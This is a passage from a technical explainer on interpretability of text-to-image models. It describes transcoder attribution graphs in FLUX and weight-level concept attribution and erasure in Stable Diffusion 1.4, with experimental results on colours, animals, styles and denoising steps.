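$$z_i\,(d_i \cdot e_j).$$

Only $z_i$ depends on the prompt. If the dot product is 0.5, a feature at strength 3 contributes 1.5, whatever else the prompt contains. Dunefsky and colleagues could therefore study a feature in the language model GPT-2 small without running the model on any text. They computed which tokens would activate the feature most and got fragments such as "owsky", "chenko" and "kowski", mostly from Polish surnames.

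Transcoder features seem about as easy to interpret as SAE features. In a blind comparison on another language model, Dunefsky and colleagues found a clear pattern in 41 of 50 transcoder features and 38 of 50 SAE features.

### A feature's input as a sum

Attention and normalization are nonlinear too. A layer's attention shares depend on the activations, and normalization divides each activation by a measure of its spread, so strengthening one feature slightly weakens the others. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) dealt with this in language models by running the model once on a prompt and holding the attention shares and divisors from that run constant. They also saved each transcoder's error and added it back, so the substitute model reproduces the original's activations on that prompt. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) applied a similar approach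 to Gemma 3, a model that takes both pictures and text as input.

With everything else frozen, the only nonlinearity left is each feature's own threshold. The input to a feature, before its ReLU, is exactly a constant plus the contributions of earlier features, transcoder errors, and the text and noise that entered the first block:

$$h = b + \sum_s A_s, \qquad A_s = z_s\,w_s \ \text{ for a feature } s.$$

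The weight $w_s$ covers every route from the earlier feature to the later one, including routes through attention, so in FLUX it applies to only one prompt and one denoising step.

Suppose FLUX is drawing "a white stop sign", and we want to explain a feature for red regions at one position in the picture. That position gives half of its attention to "sign", where a feature for typically red objects is active and writes exactly what the red feature reads. Its weight is 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. The position gives 0.3 of its attention to "white", whose feature writes in the opposite direction, so its weight is 0.3 × (−1) = −0.3. (This leaves out the matrices that attention applies along the way.)

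| Source | Strength | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Typically red object", on "sign" | 8 | 0.5 | 4 |
| "White", on "white" | 5 | −0.3 | −1.5 |
| Transcoder errors | | | 0.5 |

The contributions add up to 3. If the constant is −1, then the input is 2 and the red feature activates, although the prompt specifies white. Without the contribution from "sign", the input would be −2 and the feature would stay off.

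An attribution graph applies this sum repeatedly, first to the feature of interest, then to the features that contribute to it, and so on back toward the prompt. To build such graphs, Mazur and colleagues trained 32 transcoders, one for the text and one for the image in each of the first 16 double-stream blocks. Each has 49,152 features and an adjustment for the denoising step. The transcoders had similar or slightly lower error than SAEs with the same number of active features.

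A typical graph took 40 minutes to compute on a high-end graphics processor. Even after pruning, the median graph for an image feature had 310 nodes and about 16,000 connections. The circuits in the experiments below are small parts that the researchers picked out of these graphs.

Apart from many tiny contributions that the program drops, the sum is exact, but only for the run it describes. Suppressing a feature can also change the attention shares, which the graph doesn't predict. Mazur and colleagues therefore removed single features from the original FLUX and compared the effects on other features with the graph's predictions. The median rank correlation was 0.69 for graphs of image features and 0.56 for graphs of text features. A graph is therefore a fair guide to which features matter most, but it doesn't precisely predict the effects of an intervention.

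### Two ways to lose a baseball bat

For the prompt "a baseball bat on a table", Mazur and colleagues selected two sets of five text features. The concept features respond to the words "baseball bat". The context features respond to related words such as "batter", "hand" and "glove". Of the features that don't respond to "baseball bat", these five contributed most to the main bat feature. Ranking features by how strongly they respond to "baseball bat", a common way to choose SAE features, would have missed the context features.

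The researchers suppressed each set in 48 pictures, from 16 prompts with three random starts each. Three annotators labeled the results without knowing which features had been suppressed:

| Suppressed | Bat replaced or removed | Shape kept, identity lost |
|---|---|---|
| Concept features | 45.8% | 27.1% |
| Context features | 6.3% | 87.5% |

Suppressing the concept features often turned the bat into something related, such as a ball. Suppressing the context features usually left a plain wooden stick. With both sets suppressed, only one of the 48 pictures (2.1%) still showed a recognizable object.

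The 87.5% figure depends on who labels the pictures. When a vision-language model labeled the same pictures, it found that the object kept its shape but lost its identity in only 37.5% of them, because it still called many of the sticks bats. The context features scored higher than the concept features under both sets of labels. But whether an object is a bat or a stick is partly a matter of opinion, and the three people agreed with each other much more often than the model agreed with them.

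The same five context features can also bring out the sports meaning of "bat". For the prompt "a bat", the graph contained features for animals, baseball and parties, much as the word's text vector can allow more than one sense, but all five pictures showed a flying animal. Amplifying the baseball context features produced the baseball sense in 33% of 30 pictures at moderate strength and in 70% at high strength. At moderate strength, a baseball bat sometimes appeared next to the animal.

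So the baseball sense was present in the text stream and could affect the picture, but it was too weak to do so by itself.

### Turning a dog into a cat

Contributions can be negative, so a graph can also show what suppresses a concept. In the graph of a cat feature, Mazur and colleagues found a text feature that responds to the word "dog" and has many negative connections to cat features. They suspected that it keeps cats out of pictures of dogs.

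They tested this on 12 scenes with three random starts each, so every row covers 36 pictures:

| Prompt | Intervention | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cat | Suppress the cat features | Cat gone in 88.9% |
| Dog | Reverse the cat-suppressing feature | No cats |
| Dog | Suppress the dog features | Dog gone in 29 pictures, a cat in 1 |
| Dog | Suppress the dog features and reverse the cat-suppressing feature | A cat in 36.1% |

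Removing the dog hardly ever produced a cat. Combining the removal with a push toward the cat did so in 13 of 36 pictures, which suggests that switching animals takes both.

The researchers acknowledge a gap in the comparison. They suppressed the dog features at a strength of −60 when acting on them alone, but at only −20 in the combined test. Perhaps the weaker setting leaves enough of a generic animal for FLUX to turn into a cat, while the stronger one removes the animal entirely. None of the four conditions suppressed the dog features alone at −20, which would have settled the question.

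Reversing the cat-suppressing feature alone never put a cat in a picture of a dog, so that feature can't be the only thing that keeps cats out. A dog prompt produces strong dog features and little that would lead FLUX to draw a cat.

### White stop signs and blue strawberries

FLUX often draws a red stop sign when the prompt asks for a white one. Mazur and colleagues found an image feature that responds to red regions on any object. They traced its activation to text features for the word "red", for nearby colors such as orange and purple, and for objects that are typically red. For "a white stop sign", the contribution from "stop sign", a typically red object, outweighed the one from "white".

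Suppressing the red feature alone produced the requested color in a minority of pictures of white stop signs, black ladybugs and blue pomegranates. When the researchers also suppressed three text features in the graph that link objects to red, 26 to 30 of the 30 pictures for each prompt had the right color.

But four features might beat one simply because there are more of them. The researchers therefore compared several ways of choosing the three companions, using eight prompts with 30 random starts each:

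| Companions of the red feature | Requested color | Still red | Object destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention at all | 36.2% | 62.9% | 0.8% |
| None | 56.2% | 43.8% | 0.0% |
| Most active on the prompt's words | 64.2% | 35.4% | 0.4% |
| Largest contrast with a neutral prompt | 23.3% | 0.8% | 75.8% |
| Most often active together with the red feature | 76.7% | 1.7% | 21.7% |
| Chosen from the graph | 82.1% | 4.2% | 13.8% |

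The graph produced the requested color 5.4 percentage points more often than co-activation (the second-to-last row), but the difference is not statistically significant. Co-activation also takes far less compute. The graph's main advantage is that it destroyed fewer objects, but that result is based on one annotator's labels. When the vision-language model labeled the same pictures, the difference in destroyed objects shrank from 7.9 points to 2.5 and was no longer significant.

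Almost all of the graph's failures came from one prompt, "a blue strawberry on a white plate". The graph's companions destroyed the object in all 30 pictures from that prompt, but in only about three of the other 210. Mazur and colleagues suggest that red is part of what makes a strawberry recognizable, so removing the association with red also removes the fruit. A stop sign can still be recognized by its shape and lettering.

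However, the graph's companions had already succeeded on three of the eight prompts, which gives them an advantage over the other selection rules.

Results from two other generators support the graph more strongly. In FLUX.1 dev, the 50-step version, the graph's companions fixed the color in 81.9% of the pictures that had come out red, compared with 62.7% for co-activation, and destroyed 7.2% of objects, compared with 31.3%. In Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, they fixed the color in 65.7%, compared with 41.4%, but destroyed a third of the objects. All of these percentages rely on the vision-language model's labels.

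Color can also leak from one object to another. For "a red apple and a blue cup", the graph of the blue feature contained a few red text features, which contributed 10 to 100 times less than the main ones. Amplifying such features turned the blue object red in 25% of 80 pictures and turned the surroundings red instead in 62.5%.

### The text matters mostly at the start

Mazur and colleagues computed graphs for 20 image features at each of FLUX's four denoising steps and measured how much of the attribution came from the text. They repeated this in the other two generators at matching noise levels:

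| Share of attribution from the text | FLUX.1 schnell | FLUX.1 dev | Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pure noise | 89.9% | 77.9% | 91.5% |
| About three-quarters noise | 28.6% | 19.6% | 69.0% |
| About half noise | 11.1% | 10.8% | 56.2% |
| About a quarter noise | 5.4% | 6.1% | 36.1% |

A high share at the start is expected because an image of pure noise contains no information about cats or stop signs. In both versions of FLUX, most of the drop happens before the second measurement. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium relies on the text for much longer, partly through a direct route from the text encoder's output that bypasses the text features.

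Suppressing the text features for "cat" during the first two steps of FLUX.1 schnell removed the cat from 26 of 36 pictures, which supports the graphs. Suppressing them during the last two steps never removed it. This agrees with the SAE experiments on Stable Diffusion 1.4, in which the layout settled early. By the third step the image stream has its own cat features, and the experiment didn't test whether suppressing those would still remove the cat.

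Something similar happens from block to block within a step. Early text features respond to particular phrases, such as "crochet teddy bear". By the last double-stream block, most of the text features the researchers examined respond to the marker that ends the prompt. Early image features respond to edges and patches of color, middle ones to parts of objects, such as cat eyes, and later ones to layout, such as the surface objects stand on. The researchers interpret this as content moving from the text stream to the image stream, although they looked closely at only three blocks.

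Text features in FLUX can be active and still have almost no effect on the picture. In the prompt "a room without a cat", the word "without" activated features for emptiness, yet only 8.75% of 80 pictures had no cat. Strongly amplifying those features raised this to just 12.5%. Suppressing the text features for "cat" removed the cat from all 80.

FLUX follows the number in a prompt only approximately. When prompts asked for five objects, it drew 5.3 on average. Amplifying the text features for "four" raised the average to 5.5, amplifying those for "five" raised it to 6.4, and amplifying those for "seven" raised it to 8.1. Features for larger numbers produced more objects, but not the exact number, and amplifying "five" made the count less accurate than no intervention.

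### Watercolor and reflections

Style concepts also have circuits. Mazur and colleagues found an image feature for watercolor that drew on five stylistic features, including one for clouds and steam, one for bright mixed colors, one for light haze and one for pastel shades. Its graph contained nothing about the object in the picture. In a picture of a cat, weakening all five made the result more realistic and strengthening them added looser washes of paint, but the subject was still a cat.

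Those five features are close to what a person might list when describing a watercolor. But the evidence is a handful of pictures, and the researchers left this case out of the blind labeling because style has no clear criterion for success. The graph also doesn't prove that watercolor consists only of these parts, since it explains the input to just one watercolor feature in one block.

Reflections in water show more clearly how a concept repeats across blocks. One image feature responds to reflections but not to the reflected objects. Its graph had one dominant source, a feature in the previous block that responds to nearly the same regions. When Mazur and colleagues suppressed the later feature, the reflection weakened or disappeared in 48 of 85 pictures, but the water stayed intact in only 18 of those. Suppressing the earlier feature affected the reflection in 44 pictures and left the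 water intact in 38 of those.

Two features with nearly identical activation maps can therefore differ in what else they affect, and the maps alone give a researcher no reason to prefer the earlier one. The exact rates are uncertain because they come from one annotator and, according to the vision-language model, the earlier feature removed far fewer reflections (16 instead of 44).

Location depended on a pair of features in FLUX's text stream, one for "left" and one for "right". In scenes with a red object on the left, suppressing "left" moved the object to the right half in 39% of 80 pictures, and amplifying "right" as well raised this to 85%. This worked only in a narrow range of strengths. Tripling the strength degraded most pictures beyond recognition.

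### What the graphs leave out

An attribution graph explains one feature at one position, in one block and at one denoising step. Explaining the whole image of a cat would require graphs for many features at many positions, along with an account of how those features combine.

The explanation is incomplete even for a single feature. On average, earlier features account for 46% of an image feature's input. Transcoder errors, whose contents are unknown, account for another 30%. The text encoding and the noisy image directly supply 12%, and the rest is lost to thresholds and pruning. The explanation is much more complete for text features, covering 84% of their input.

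Freezing attention hides another part of the mechanism. In the stop-sign example, half of the image position's attention went to "sign". The graph includes that number as a fixed value but leaves out the computation that produced it, which is also part of how FLUX draws a stop sign.

The graphs also end before FLUX's last three double-stream blocks and its 38 single-stream blocks, which the transcoders don't cover. The effects of every intervention pass through those blocks before reaching the picture, so the experiments show that a change had an effect but not how it produced the final pixels. Transcoders for the single-stream blocks would have needed more computing power than the researchers had.

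The choice of cases matters more for how far the results generalize. Mazur and colleagues inspected about 2,000 features and followed up the promising ones, usually at one or two strengths. Blind labeling protects against wishful reading of the pictures, but it doesn't correct for choosing cases that work. The 36.1% for dogs and cats is therefore weak evidence of how often the same approach would turn a penguin into a puffin.

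### Weights that promote or suppress a concept

Nguyen, Phan and Doan (2024), in *Unveiling Concept Attribution in Diffusion Models*, also looked for parts that work for and against a concept, but in the weights of Stable Diffusion 1.4 instead of its activations. Their method scores each weight $w_i$ by

$$w_i\,\frac{\partial J}{\partial w_i},$$

where $J$ measures how strongly the model produces the concept. This estimates how much $J$ would fall if the weight were zero. It's the same product that Cones uses to select its "concept neurons", though Cones applies it to the training error for a new subject.

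To erase a concept such as "parachute", they let $J$ be the squared difference between the noise estimate for "parachute" and the one for an empty prompt. Deleting the weights with the highest scores brings the two estimates closer, so the word has less effect. They deleted at most 0.1% of the weights in the MLP layers, which could still be 10,000 weights in a layer of 10 million.

They did this for ten kinds of object in turn, and a classifier judged 500 pictures of each. On average, it recognized the erased object in 1.8% of pictures, down from 78.2%. Recognition of the other nine fell from 78.2% to 71.2%, so some of the deleted weights also served other objects. Artists with similar styles also shared weights, so erasing Rembrandt's style could affect Caravaggio's.

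The type of layer made a big difference:

| Where they deleted weights | Erased object still recognized | Other objects still recognized |
|---|---|---|
| MLP layers | 1.8% | 71.2% |
| Self-attention | 5.3% | 58.0% |
| Cross-attention | 25.4% | 42.3% |
| Residual connections | 19.0% | 20.9% |

Deleting cross-attention weights did more harm to other objects and less to the target. This is consistent with cross-attention using the same matrices to process every word. It also gives some support to tracing circuits through MLP layers, as DifFRACT does, although Stable Diffusion 1.4 is a much older design than FLUX.

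Nguyen and colleagues then deleted weights that seemed to work *against* a concept. Here $J$ was the model's accuracy at estimating the noise in five real photographs of the object, and they removed the weights with the most negative scores:

| Object | Recognized before | Recognized after |
|---|---|---|
| Cassette player | 7.2% | 27.6% |
| Chain saw | 69.0% | 98.2% |
| Church | 76.2% | 93.8% |
| Gas pump | 79.0% | 94.6% |
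| Tench (a fish) | 80.4% | 93.4% |

The other objects lost at most about four percentage points. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that the model contains weights that suppress a concept.

That may be too strong. As in Cones, the choice of weights brings in information from the photographs. The researchers also picked photographs that the classifier recognized correctly, then used the same classifier to grade the results. The deletions may have partly taught the model to draw more typical chain saws.

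In another test, which did not use the photographs, Nguyen and colleagues returned to the first definition of $J$ and enlarged the negative weights instead of deleting them. Doubling them cut recognition of the target to 3.5% and left recognition of the other objects at 70.6%, so negative weights can work against a concept. But the effect was erratic. Multiplying the weights by 1.5 changed almost nothing, and multiplying them by 3 cut recognition of the other objects to 35.8%.

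A suppressing weight is present for every prompt, whereas the cat-suppressing feature in FLUX is active only when the prompt mentions a dog. Both methods indicate that how strongly a generator draws a concept depends on the balance between the parts that strengthen it and those that suppress it.

Nguyen and colleagues go further, concluding that knowledge of a concept is localized in a small number of weights. Their own attacks on the edited models are evidence against this. Programs that search for prompts to recover an erased concept brought back churches in 40% to 48% of attempts and parachutes in 46% to 56%. Most competing erasure methods resisted the attacks less well, which they take as support for localization. But as with memorized pictures, anything a prompt can recover must still be in the weights they did not edit.
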